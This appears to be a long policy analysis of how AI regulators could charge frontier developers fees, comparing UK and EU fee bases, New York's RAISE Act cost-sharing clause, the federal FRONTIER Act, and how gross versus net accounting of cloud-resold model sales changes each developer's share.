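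Anthropic is closer to breaking even. It had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and a small operating profit, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI's Q2 revenue rose 18% sequentially to $6.7 billion*. It was not clear how Anthropic had calculated that profit, and it had left out share-based pay in the past. Whether share-based pay is counted could decide if a company near break-even owes anything, though it makes no difference for OpenAI, whose cap is zero either way. A regulator using profit would have to require a figure from audited accounts, as the EU does.

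Even a modest profit would produce only a small fee. If Anthropic made a profit of $1 billion in a year, its cap would be $500,000, while a group with $100 billion of profit would have a cap of $50 million. Suppose an AI regulator needed $20 million and supervised these two firms and OpenAI, and all three had the same number of users. The most profitable group would pay $19.5 million, including the whole cost of supervising OpenAI, which might be its closest competitor. If that group left the market, the regulator could collect only $500,000. The EU's rules assume that some provider always remains below its cap, which is reasonable for a system that includes Alphabet and Meta but risky for one that charges only specialist AI firms.

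OpenAI's losses also come largely from the work that a frontier AI regulator would supervise. The company spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, nearly as much as its operating loss. Under a profit cap, a developer can reduce its fee by spending more on training new models.

Ability to pay is a weak reason to accept this. A fee of 0.03% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would have been about $3.9 million, roughly a five-thousandth of its research spending. Relief for small or non-profit developers would protect the firms that might struggle to pay, without exempting a company that can raise billions from investors.

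### Revenue from a defined activity

Since April 2020 the UK has charged a 2% digital services tax on the revenue that social media services, search engines and online marketplaces earn from UK users. The tax funds public services in general, but companies have to identify this revenue much as they would for a regulatory fee.

A group is liable if the three activities bring in more than £500 million worldwide and more than £25 million of that comes from UK users. The first £25 million from UK users is untaxed. A group with £3 billion of worldwide revenue from these activities, including £525 million from UK users, therefore pays 2% of £500 million, or £10 million.

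The allowance prevents a jump at the UK threshold. A group whose UK revenue rises from £25 million to £26 million owes £20,000, whereas crossing Ofcom's £10 million exemption line can cost a global company more than £1 million. The worldwide threshold still creates a jump. A group with £225 million of UK revenue owes nothing if its worldwide revenue is £499 million, but £4 million if it is £501 million.

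The company must work out which revenue comes from the three activities and which users are in the UK. When a payment also covers other things, the Finance Act 2020, which created the tax, requires a "just and reasonable" split, as Ofcom does for qualifying worldwide revenue. The Act sets no formula, so the company chooses a method, which HMRC, the tax authority, can challenge.

HM Treasury's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) explains that companies can locate users from information they already hold and make "reasonable adjustments" to work out the relevant revenue. HMRC had found no avoidance or fraud. Disputes were limited and mostly about how to interpret the rules, and most errors came from companies that had taken reasonable care. The tax raised £380 million in 2021–22 and £808 million in 2024–25.

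This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that companies attributed their revenue correctly. The review gives no figure for how much revenue HMRC moved into or out of the tax after checking returns. Receipts in 2021–22 were almost 40% above a forecast that had allowed for avoidance and mistakes, but the UK's digital advertising market grew by 41% in 2021, which could explain the difference. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *An updated look at the UK DST* (2026), criticised the review for not re-examining the original reasons for the tax, but that is separate from whether attribution works.

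Companies also gain much more from a favourable revenue split under the tax than they would under a typical regulatory fee. Moving £100 million out of the base saves £2 million at the 2% rate, but only £20,000 to £30,000 at Ofcom's indicated tariff. If disputes have been manageable under the tax, they should be manageable under a much smaller fee on similar revenue. The comparison is less helpful for AI sold inside other products without a separate price.

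For services with low profits, the tax lets a group choose an alternative rate of 0.8 times the operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. This is lower than the standard 2% rate when the margin is below 2.5%. If the group with £525 million of UK revenue earned it all from one activity with a 1% margin, it would pay £4 million instead of £10 million. If the activity made a loss, it would pay nothing. The calculation requires the profit from one activity in one country, an even narrower figure than the one the EU's experts thought too hard to identify, but only groups that expect to save money need to do it. An AI fee with the same exception would again let many developers pay nothing.

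The tax also gives partial relief when several countries charge the same sale. When a marketplace connects a UK user with someone in a country that has a similar tax, the UK halves its charge on that transaction. An AI regulator could give similar relief for sales that a foreign regulator also charges, but it would have to trace where the buyer and seller in each sale were.

If a fee applies to a defined activity, the definition has to keep up with the market. The digital services tax covers social media, search and online marketplaces, so it does not reach sales of model access by the token. An AI fee could define its base as revenue from providing access to frontier models. That would cover subscriptions and token sales, but the regulator would still need rules for advertising, resale and bundles.

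### Fixed charges by revenue band

A regulator that doubts it can measure AI revenue precisely could charge fixed sums to firms in broad size bands. The UK's economic crime levy works this way. It helps pay for action against money laundering, and the businesses that money-laundering rules cover, such as banks and casinos, pay according to their UK revenue. *Economic Crime Levy* (2026), a government policy paper, gives the charges that apply from April 2026:

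| Band | UK revenue | Yearly charge | Charge as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | up to £10.2m | nothing | none |
| A | over £10.2m, up to £36m | £10,200 | 0.1% falling to 0.028% |
| B | over £36m, up to £500m | £36,000 | 0.1% falling to 0.007% |
| C | over £500m, up to £1bn | £500,000 | 0.1% falling to 0.05% |
| D | over £1bn | £1m | 0.1% or less |

HMRC's payment guidance, *Pay your Economic Crime Levy*, lists the same bands but gives £10,000 for Band A and £10,200 for the equivalent band in earlier years. These two figures seem to be swapped, since Radmore's *HMRC confirms Economic Crime Levy changes* also gives £10,200 as the new charge. Each charge is 0.1% of the revenue at the bottom of its band, so no business pays more than 0.1% of its revenue, as the government intended.

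A firm's exact revenue within a band doesn't affect its fee. A bank with UK revenue of £300 million pays £36,000 even if its estimate is wrong by £150 million in either direction. For AI developers, bands could make many disputes about attribution unnecessary. If one way of splitting a bundle gave a developer $2 billion of AI revenue and another gave it $5 billion, the fee would be the same under a band from $1 billion to $10 billion.

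The remaining arguments would concern firms near the edge of a band. A business whose UK revenue grows from £500 million to £501 million pays an extra £464,000, nearly half of its additional revenue, so it has a strong reason to find an accounting method that keeps it at £500 million. Narrower bands make each jump in the fee smaller but put more firms near an edge. A regulator could remove the jumps by charging each slice of revenue at its own rate, as many income taxes do, but it would then need an exact revenue figure again.

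Wide bands also treat very different firms alike. Until April 2026, a business with UK revenue of £37 million paid the same £36,000 as one with £999 million. The government then split that band at £500 million, and the charge rose to £500,000 for an estimated 100 to 110 businesses. A firm with £1.1 billion and a firm with £50 billion both pay £1 million. An AI fee with a similar top band would charge Anthropic and OpenAI no more than a developer a small fraction of their size. The regulator could add higher bands, but it would have to revise them often because an AI firm's revenue can grow more than tenfold in a year.

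Fixed charges don't automatically add up to a regulator's costs either. If three firms pay $1 million each and one drops into a band with a $100,000 charge, the regulator loses $900,000 unless it raises the other charges. Ofcom avoids this by recalculating its tariff each year, and a regulator using bands could recalculate its fixed charges in the same way.

A banded fee still requires a definition of revenue. The economic crime levy uses a firm's whole UK revenue, including sales unrelated to the activities that make it liable, so a conglomerate can fall into a high band because of its other businesses. An AI regulator could base the bands on AI revenue instead, which would reduce that problem and still allow for some error in attributing revenue.

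| Base | Where it is in use | What the regulator must measure | Main problem for an AI fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-group turnover | Thresholds in New York and California | Total revenue in the group's accounts | Charges a conglomerate for business unrelated to AI |
| Profit | Cap on the EU platform fee | The group's worldwide profit | Loss-making developers pay nothing and others cover their share |
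| Revenue from a defined activity | UK digital services tax | Revenue from the activity, including its share of mixed sales | Bundles and internal use are hard to value |
| Revenue bands | UK economic crime levy | Which band a firm's revenue falls in | Large jumps at the edges and equal charges for very unequal firms |

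## Sharing out a regulator's costs under US frontier AI laws

New York and California already use revenue to decide which frontier developers face their strictest rules, and New York will also make those developers pay for its oversight office. New York's law sets a precise revenue threshold, but it doesn't specify how to divide the office's costs among the developers above it.

### The $500 million threshold

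The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 identified the biggest developers by what they spent on computing power, but lawmakers had agreed to replace that test with one based on revenue, according to the National Law Review. Revenue is easier to check because a developer's total is already in its accounts, while a developer that owns its chips has to estimate what each training run cost.

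The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. All gross revenue of a developer's affiliates for the previous calendar year counts towards the law's $500 million threshold, whatever they sell and wherever their customers are. Affiliates are the companies that control the developer, the companies it controls, and any others under the same control.

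Determining who is covered therefore doesn't require attributing revenue to a model. Google doesn't need to work out how much of its advertising revenue depends on Gemini, because Alphabet's total revenue is hundreds of times the $500 million threshold. xAI's own sales might have been above or below that threshold, but SpaceX's revenue now puts it far above.

A bank that trained one frontier model only for its own staff would be a large frontier developer, but a laboratory with billions from investors and no sales would not. The laboratory would still have to report serious safety incidents, but it would pay nothing towards the office that receives the reports.

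Because the test uses the previous calendar year, a stand-alone developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2029.

The Act doesn't define control, so it's unclear whether a large minority investor counts as an affiliate. It also doesn't specify the date on which two companies must be affiliated for the affiliate rule to apply. If a group with $10 billion of revenue buys a small developer in June, the developer might become large immediately, because its new affiliates earned that money in the previous year, or it might not become large until the following January.

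New York took its two classes of developer, ordinary and large, from California's SB 53, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws also require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but California's has no equivalent of New York's charge. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws because all three have requirements in common. Those requirements are safety duties, so they don't establish that Illinois uses the same revenue test.

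### New York's charging clause

Section 1428 of the RAISE Act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. Developers file the statement with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which also supervises banks and insurers. DIGIT has opened registration, and developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

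In the statement, a developer gives its names, addresses, contacts and main owners. The Act's list doesn't include revenue, although the office can ask for more information. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of a frontier model or anything else in the statement changes materially.

Under the same section, large frontier developers "shall be assessed in pro rata shares" to meet the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act. This means each developer is charged a proportional share of those costs. The Act doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to, whereas Parliament named a base for Ofcom's fee.

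Lawyers may also disagree about which costs the developers share. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the charge as covering DFS's costs of administering the disclosure obligations. The Act's wording is broader and refers to all the obligations in the statutory article, so the cost of reviewing safety incident reports should count as well.

DIGIT also does work outside the RAISE Act. Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of DFS, described it to legislators as a central body for "digital safety and technological governance" (Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). DFS can charge AI developers only for the RAISE Act work, so it will have to separate those costs from its others. For example, DIGIT might spend $2 million on frontier AI, $3 million on other online safety work, and $1 million on managers and offices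 that serve both. If DFS divides the shared $1 million in proportion to direct spending, AI developers would owe $2.4 million. If it divides the shared amount equally, they would owe $2.5 million.

In November 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the Act. Developers probably won't pay for it through this charge, because DFS levies the charge and suing a developer is not obviously "administering" the law, but the Act doesn't rule it out. The Act also doesn't specify whether developers must repay what DFS spent on DIGIT before January 2027, whereas Ofcom's fee payers must repay what it spent on preparations.

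The first bills should be small. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that DIGIT got its first full-time employee only in September 2026. But the Act doesn't cap the total, and new supervisory teams can grow quickly. Asrow told the legislators that DFS had tripled its virtual currency staff under her leadership.

After a hearing, DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 a day ($365,000 over a full year) for failing to register or giving false information. If a developer doesn't pay its share on time, DIGIT can levy an amount equal to what it owes, though it's unclear whether this only collects the debt or doubles it as a penalty. These sums are trivial for a company with billions in revenue. The ban on operating without paying is more serious, and it could turn a disagreement about a formula into a dispute over whether a developer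 may run its models in New York.

### Five ways to divide the costs

DFS could divide the costs in at least five ways, and each requires different information from developers.

| Basis for the shares | What each developer reports | What DFS has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Nothing beyond its registration | Whether two developers in one group pay once or twice |
| Group revenue | Last year's gross revenue, including affiliates | Who the affiliates are, and whether sales between them count |
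| Frontier model revenue | Revenue from frontier models, and how it calculated the figure | How to treat bundles, resale, advertising and smaller models |
| New York revenue | Sales to customers in the state | Whether to use the billing address or the place where people use the model |
| Number of models | A list of its frontier models | When a new version becomes a separate model |

Equal shares would be the easiest to administer, because DIGIT has to publish a list of registered developers anyway and would only need to divide the cost by the number of names. But a developer with $600 million of revenue would pay as much as Alphabet. The wording also fits this reading poorly, since legislators who wanted equal shares could have written "equal".

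Group revenue fits the text better. It is the only measure of a developer's size that the Act defines, and every large frontier developer has already had to compare it with $500 million. But calculating a fee requires an exact figure, whereas a rough one is usually enough to tell whether a group is above the threshold. Suppose a group's AI laboratory sells $1 billion of model access to the group's cloud company, which resells it for $1.2 billion. Adding up the two companies' revenue gives $2.2 billion, but the group's consolidated accounts would show $1.2 billion. Both figures are above the threshold, but the group's share of the costs would depend on which one was used.

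A group might also own two companies that have each trained a frontier model. Both would be large frontier developers, and each would count the whole group's revenue as its own. DFS would then charge fees on the same revenue twice, unless it treated the two companies as one payer.

The disclosure statement is only weak evidence against any revenue-based reading. The Act doesn't require the statement to include revenue, and it lets a developer wait two years before renewing the statement, although revenue changes every year. But DIGIT can ask for more information and could collect revenue figures on a separate yearly form.

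Basing the charge on frontier model revenue would match it most closely to the activity that New York supervises, but would bring back all the attribution problems that the threshold avoids. A developer would have to separate its frontier models from its smaller ones and estimate the frontier models' share of every bundle. It could also be at risk if DIGIT rejected its method, because the Act protects a developer's good-faith statements about catastrophic risk but has no such protection for false information in a disclosure statement. If DFS chose this basis, it would be fairer to approve methods in advance or offer a safe harbour, a simple calculation that developers could use without having to justify it.

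A share based on New York revenue would be easier to defend against the complaint, which Google and Meta have made about Ofcom's fee, that the regulator is charging for business done elsewhere. But the RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operating in the state, whether or not anyone there pays for them. A developer with a laboratory in Manhattan and no customers in New York would therefore be subject to the Act but owe nothing. It can also be unclear which state a sale belongs to, such as when an insurer based in New York buys tokens for its claims staff in Texas.

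DIGIT could charge developers for each frontier model, which would not require revenue figures. It could start by counting the models in the transparency reports that developers must publish whenever they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Those reports would miss models kept for internal use, which the Act also covers and which bring in no revenue. A charge per model would reach them if developers had to list them, but it would also give developers a reason to present a new model as a minor update to an old one.

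### How the department charges banks and insurers

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) told legislators that assessments on the firms it supervises pay for all its work and that it receives nothing from the state's general budget. DFS supervises more than 3,000 financial institutions, so an error in one firm's share barely affects the others. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so each developer's bill will depend much more on the formula and on which other developers register.

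Section 206 of the state's Financial Services Law governs the existing charges. Like the RAISE Act, it refers to operating expenses, "including all direct and indirect costs", and to pro rata shares. Unlike the RAISE Act, it also specifies how to divide the costs among insurers, in proportion to the premiums they receive for insuring people and property in New York. For banks, it lets the superintendent, who heads DFS, choose just and reasonable proportions. In a 2023 regulation, DFS set out how it charges virtual currency firms.

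The insurance rule is the closest existing model for a charge on New York revenue, because premiums are an insurer's sales. But legislators named that base for insurers and named none for AI developers, so they probably left the choice to DFS, as they did for banks.

DFS could defend that choice more easily if it made it in a regulation, as it did for virtual currency firms. The RAISE Act gives DIGIT the power to adopt regulations, and New York agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it. If developers first saw the formula on their invoices, they could argue that DFS had skipped this step. Meta and TikTok won with a similar argument against the EU's platform fee.

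### Revenue tests and fees in federal proposals

Developers have suggested revenue thresholds to Congress but have been less keen on fees. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would exempt start-ups and very small companies from federal rules using a threshold for either annual revenue or research and development spending. The framework gives no amounts, but when Anthropic published it in July 2025, the company suggested cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing would be exempt under a revenue threshold but not under a research threshold.

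OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint asks Congress to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, from the general budget. It includes neither a fee nor a revenue threshold. OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but would let developers release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, even if the cause was a lack of staff. If Congress underfunded CAISI, more models would reach the public without an evaluation. A fee that rose with CAISI's workload would reduce that risk.

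Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill dated July 2026, includes a fee and sets thresholds that combine revenue with spending on AI development. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million of revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending. OpenAI would probably count as very large based on its 2025 revenue and research spending alone.

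The table compares the bill with the state laws for four hypothetical companies, each of which has trained a frontier model.

| Revenue last year | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | New York and California | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | $3bn | not large | not large |
| $300m | $400m | $2bn | not large | large |
| $200bn | $600bn | $600m | large | not large |
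| $6bn | $8bn | $15bn | large | very large |

The federal test leaves out the third company, a conglomerate that does relatively little AI work, and includes the second, a young developer with modest sales. It also responds to growth sooner, because a developer would check its figures on the first day of every month. Like the state laws, it does not cover a developer that has no revenue.

Adding a spending test makes the threshold harder to apply. AI development spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, but apparently not running finished models for customers. If a developer uses the same data centre for both kinds of work, it has to split the data centre's cost between them. The bill would therefore replace the problem of attributing revenue with one of attributing costs, though only developers close to $1 billion or $10 billion would need to attribute them precisely.

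The FRONTIER Act's affiliate rule also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It mentions only companies that control a developer through an intermediary, while New York's rule also covers those that control one directly. Read literally, the bill would leave out the revenue of a parent company that owned a developer directly. The Commerce Department official in charge could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but couldn't lower them, so only Congress could extend the rules to smaller developers.

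The FRONTIER Act copies much of New York's registration clause, including the ban on operating without a current statement and payment, but its fee is narrower. Large frontier developers would pay only the cost of running the registration system, not the cost of the government's work on incident reports or emergency orders. Like the RAISE Act, the bill has no rule for dividing the registration cost among developers.

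Developers would pay much of the cost of oversight directly to private firms rather than through the government. Every large developer would hire an independent auditor each year, and very large ones would also hire a licensed verification organisation to assess how well they manage catastrophic risks. Because each developer would pay for its own checks, nobody would need to attribute revenue to share out those costs. The drawback is that developers would choose and pay the firms that check them, so the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and forbids linking an auditor's payment to its findings.

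If the bill passed, New York might have little left to charge for. The bill would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas such as risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the RAISE Act. An argument that duties already in force are not "new" looks weak, because the bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as from adopting them. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, a member would need to introduce it again. Federal agencies could also challenge the state laws without new legislation. President Trump has ordered them to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks New York's and California's could be prime targets.

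## Counting a sale once when a cloud company resells the model

If New York divides its costs in proportion to revenue, it will need a rule for models sold through a cloud company. When a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon, Anthropic and Amazon both record revenue from the sale. Depending on the rule, the fee could apply to the whole $100, part of it, or more than $100.

### The accounting test for principal and agent

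American companies use the revenue standard ASC 606, and companies in many other countries use IFRS 15. Both apply essentially the same test when two firms are involved in a sale. The firm that controls the product or service before the customer gets it is the principal, and it records the full price as revenue (gross reporting). An agent only arranges for another firm to supply the customer, so it records just its commission (net reporting).

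A bookshop that buys a novel for $12 and sells it for $20 controls the book in between, so it is the principal and records $20. A website that lists another shop's books and keeps $2 per sale is an agent and records $2. Control is harder to judge for a service such as text from an AI model, which doesn't exist until the customer asks for it. Accountants look at three indicators: which firm is mainly responsible to the customer for delivering the service, which firm loses money if capacity goes unsold, and which firm can set the price. No indicator is decisive on its own, and the firm that collects the money need not be the principal. A company applies the test to each kind of sale, so it can be the principal in some and the agent in others.

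The indicators can conflict, as they do for Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models. Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, explain that Bedrock's public terms name Anthropic as the seller and that Anthropic's own terms govern how customers use the model. Amazon sends the invoice and supplies the servers. Anthropic therefore looks like the principal based on responsibility to the customer, and also based on pricing, which Anthropic says it controls. The risk of unsold capacity points partly to Amazon, because Amazon earns less from Bedrock if customers buy fewer tokens, although the analysts believe that Anthropic also pays Amazon a flat fee. On balance, Anthropic has a reasonable case for recording the full price.

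### How Anthropic and OpenAI record partner sales

Anthropic records the customer's full price as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense. In 2025, 47% of its sales, or about $2.16 billion, went through Amazon and Google, up from 11% in 2023, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which cites a Reuters report on Anthropic's confidential prospectus. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million for distribution, or 16 cents per dollar of these sales.

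The 16 cents probably leaves out most of what Anthropic pays to run the model. Anthropic records distribution fees under sales, marketing and partner costs, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a separate fee that Amazon charges for its servers.

OpenAI recorded only its own cut of sales through cloud partners, about 20 cents per dollar, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* attributes the 20% figure to sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud, where OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider. OpenAI is more like a supplier than an agent in these sales, because Microsoft deals with the customer, but it still records $20 of the customer's $100.

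OpenAI in turn pays Microsoft 20% of its own revenue, and reports that revenue before deducting the payment. So if a customer buys a $100 subscription directly from OpenAI, OpenAI records $100 and pays Microsoft $20. If the customer spends the $100 on OpenAI's models through Azure, OpenAI records $20 and Microsoft keeps $80.

News outlets reported these terms in early 2026, and the companies can renegotiate them. If Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of Azure sales in exchange for a concession elsewhere, OpenAI would record no revenue from those sales, even if customers bought just as much. OpenAI's other partnerships may work differently. By May 2026, it had begun selling through Amazon under the same kind of arrangement as Anthropic, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. If OpenAI records the full price of Amazon sales, the same tokens could add $100 to its revenue when bought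 from Amazon and $20 when bought from Microsoft.

Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about which of them is a principal. The conclusion depends on their contracts and on how they justify their accounting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, is dated 26 October. The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before publishing its letters with the company. Any letters about how Anthropic accounts for partner sales could therefore appear around the end of 2026 and would help a fee regulator understand the contracts.

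### What the difference is worth

Albergotti's source said in April 2026 that gross reporting would add up to $8 billion to OpenAI's annual run rate. If OpenAI's share was always 20%, customers were spending about $10 billion a year through its partners, and OpenAI recorded $2 billion of that. This roughly fits Dubach's estimate that Microsoft was earning $11 billion a year from reselling OpenAI's models. The difference between gross and net reporting may since have grown to as much as $20 billion, the gap between the two run rates that outlets reported for OpenAI in the autumn.

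OpenAI separately told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars, according to 龙. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that the company's revenue would fall by about 6% to 10% if it reported net. At the $65 billion run rate Anthropic had reached by July, that is $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion, so OpenAI's claim is plausible. In the 2025 accounts, distribution fees were $351 million, or 7.7% of revenue, which is within that range.

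OpenAI's revenue figure excludes Albergotti's $8 billion, while Anthropic's includes the 6% to 10%. To compare the companies, a regulator should either add the $8 billion to OpenAI's revenue or subtract the 6% to 10% from Anthropic's. Doing both would put OpenAI on a gross basis and Anthropic on a net one.

The choice can change which company looks larger. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI's run rate was about $25 billion and Anthropic's about $30 billion.

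| Method | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| As each company reports | $25bn | $30bn |
| Both gross | up to $33bn | $30bn |
| Both net | $25bn | $27bn to $28bn |

Anthropic has more revenue than OpenAI if both report net, but OpenAI could have more if both report gross. The ranking can change because Anthropic's net share of a partner sale is about 84 cents per dollar, while OpenAI's is about 20 cents. Part of that gap exists because Anthropic has to pay for the servers out of its 84 cents, while Microsoft presumably pays for OpenAI's out of the 80 cents it keeps.

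### A $100 sale under Ofcom's rule

Under Ofcom's rule, a provider counts partner sales gross or net according to how it records them in its own accounts, and it can't then subtract amounts that it normally treats as costs. Ofcom doesn't charge fees on revenue from tokens sold to other firms, but an AI regulator might copy its rule.

The table shows the accounting for two $100 sales. It uses the reported 16% distribution fee for Claude and assumes that Google charges another $34 for servers.

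| | Claude through Google | OpenAI's model through Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Developer's revenue | $100 | $20 |
| Developer's payments to the cloud company | $50 | nothing |
| Cloud company's revenue | $50 | $100 |
| Cloud company's share after paying the developer | $50 | $80 |

Anthropic treats the $50 it pays Google as a cost, so it can't deduct it. At a tariff of 0.025%, $1 billion of customer spending would cost Anthropic $250,000 in fees and OpenAI $50,000.

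When the regulator has a fixed budget to recover, a developer that reports gross revenue pays a higher fee if its rival reports less than gross. Suppose the regulator needs $10 million from two developers, and customers spend $10 billion on each developer's models, all through cloud companies. One developer reports the full amount and the other records only 20% of it, so their fee bases are $10 billion and $2 billion. The first pays $8.33 million and the second $1.67 million. If both reported gross, each would pay $5 million.

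Requiring both developers to report net revenue would barely help. If the first developer's net share were 84%, its base would be $8.4 billion, compared with $2 billion for the other, and it would still pay $8.08 million of the $10 million.

The accounting method can also determine whether a developer is liable at all. If customers spend $1 billion through partners on each of two developers' models, one developer might record $1 billion in revenue and the other $200 million. Only the first would exceed New York's and California's $500 million threshold, unless other revenue or large affiliates put the second above it too. The laws refer to "gross" revenue, but the second developer could argue that $200 million is its gross revenue because it has not deducted any costs from that amount.

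Ofcom's approach has advantages. Auditors may already have checked the figures, and a company can't show investors one amount and the regulator another. Companies also have little reason to choose net reporting to reduce the fee. A developer preparing to sell shares would be unlikely to remove $800 million from its reported revenue to save $200,000. A maximum fine set at 10% of revenue could be a stronger reason, since net reporting would lower it from $100 million to $20 million on $1 billion of customer spending.

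### When the cloud company is also liable

Google trains frontier models as well as reselling Claude, so it could owe the fee too. If its fee base included everything it earns from Claude sales, the first sale in the table would add $100 to Anthropic's base and $50 to Google's. The customer paid $100, but the fee would apply to $150. For the OpenAI sale, the fee would apply to $120 if Microsoft were liable. In general:

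combined fee base = customer's payment + payments between liable firms

Double counting would change how a regulator with a fixed budget to recover splits the bill among firms, but not the total it collects. A $100 sale directly from a developer would add $100 to the combined base, while the same sale through a liable partner could add $150. This would shift part of the bill from firms that sell directly to firms that sell through liable partners.

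The same thing happens when one liable developer builds a product on another's model. Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner 2026). Suppose Microsoft sells an assistant for $30 and pays Anthropic $10 for the tokens it uses. Microsoft records $30 in revenue and Anthropic records $10, so the fee applies to $40.

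To correct for double counting, a regulator needs to know how each firm recorded the sale. Dubach subtracts all $11 billion of Microsoft's resold OpenAI revenue, treating it as already included in OpenAI's own figure. But if OpenAI records only 20% of those sales, the overlap is about $2.2 billion. The other $8.8 billion appears only in Microsoft's revenue, so subtracting it would leave those sales out of the total. Dubach applies one assumption about principals and agents to the whole industry and acknowledges that the accounting question is unsettled.

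### Computing power sold to developers

Cloud companies also earn revenue by selling computing power to developers. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, about 57 cents for every dollar of its revenue, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. It has promised to spend at least $269 billion with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue and no plan to sell ads*). The commitments run into the 2030s, and Anthropic owes the minimum amounts even if it uses less capacity than expected.

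If the fee base included all AI-related revenue, SpaceX could owe far more for renting servers to Anthropic than for selling its own Grok models. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it has ordered is available, according to Zinner. That is about $37 billion a year, or twice SpaceX's total revenue in 2025. Either company can cancel the agreement after an initial period.

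Some of this is double counting. If a customer pays Anthropic $20 and Anthropic spends $11 of it on Google's servers, the same $11 appears in both companies' revenue. But in the first half of 2025 Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing, so at least half of that spending must have come from investors or other sources rather than from customers buying access to a model. The cloud companies were selling computing, and charging them a frontier-model fee on it would make little sense even if no other firm had recorded the money as revenue.

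The simplest solution is to define the fee base as revenue from providing access to models, which leaves out server rental. A regulator couldn't just use a cloud company's published "AI revenue" as the base, because that figure can include both. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that renting out infrastructure made up more than 80% of the AI business at Microsoft's and Google's clouds, while Bedrock, Amazon's service for accessing models, brought in 37% of its cloud's AI revenue. The largest computing deals are also hard to find in suppliers' accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that Anthropic's deals with Google and Amazon appear only inside larger totals. The regulator would therefore have to ask for a breakdown.

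### Charging the developer on the customer's price

A regulator could charge each developer a fee on the price the end customer pays for the model and leave the cloud company's share out of its own base. Each sale in the earlier example would then add $100 to the developer's base, however the firms recorded it.

Anthropic already reports this amount. OpenAI could calculate it without seeing Microsoft's invoices, as long as its share is a fixed percentage. For example, if OpenAI received $2 billion at 20%, customers spent $10 billion. If Microsoft paid a flat fee or nothing, the calculation wouldn't work and Microsoft would have to report the sales. It might prefer to send the figures straight to the regulator, since OpenAI competes with it for customers. Such information is commercially sensitive for the AI company too. Anthropic's prospectus warns that cloud companies can see its prices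 and contract terms, according to 龙.

OpenAI could object that it would pay a fee on $80 it never received. At a tariff of 0.025%, the fee on a $100 sale is 2.5 cents, or 0.125% of OpenAI's $20. That is five times the rate on a direct sale but still small, and OpenAI could negotiate for Microsoft to pay part of the fee. The regulator's work also depends on what the model can do, not on how the two companies divide the customer's money.

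### Deducting payments to other liable firms

The regulator could instead let each firm subtract from its revenue what it pays to other liable firms. This works like a value-added tax, where each business effectively pays tax on the value it adds. In the Claude sale, Anthropic would pay the fee on $50 and Google on $50. In the OpenAI sale, OpenAI would pay on $20 and Microsoft on $80. If every firm in the chain is liable, the amounts subject to the fee add up to the customer's $100.

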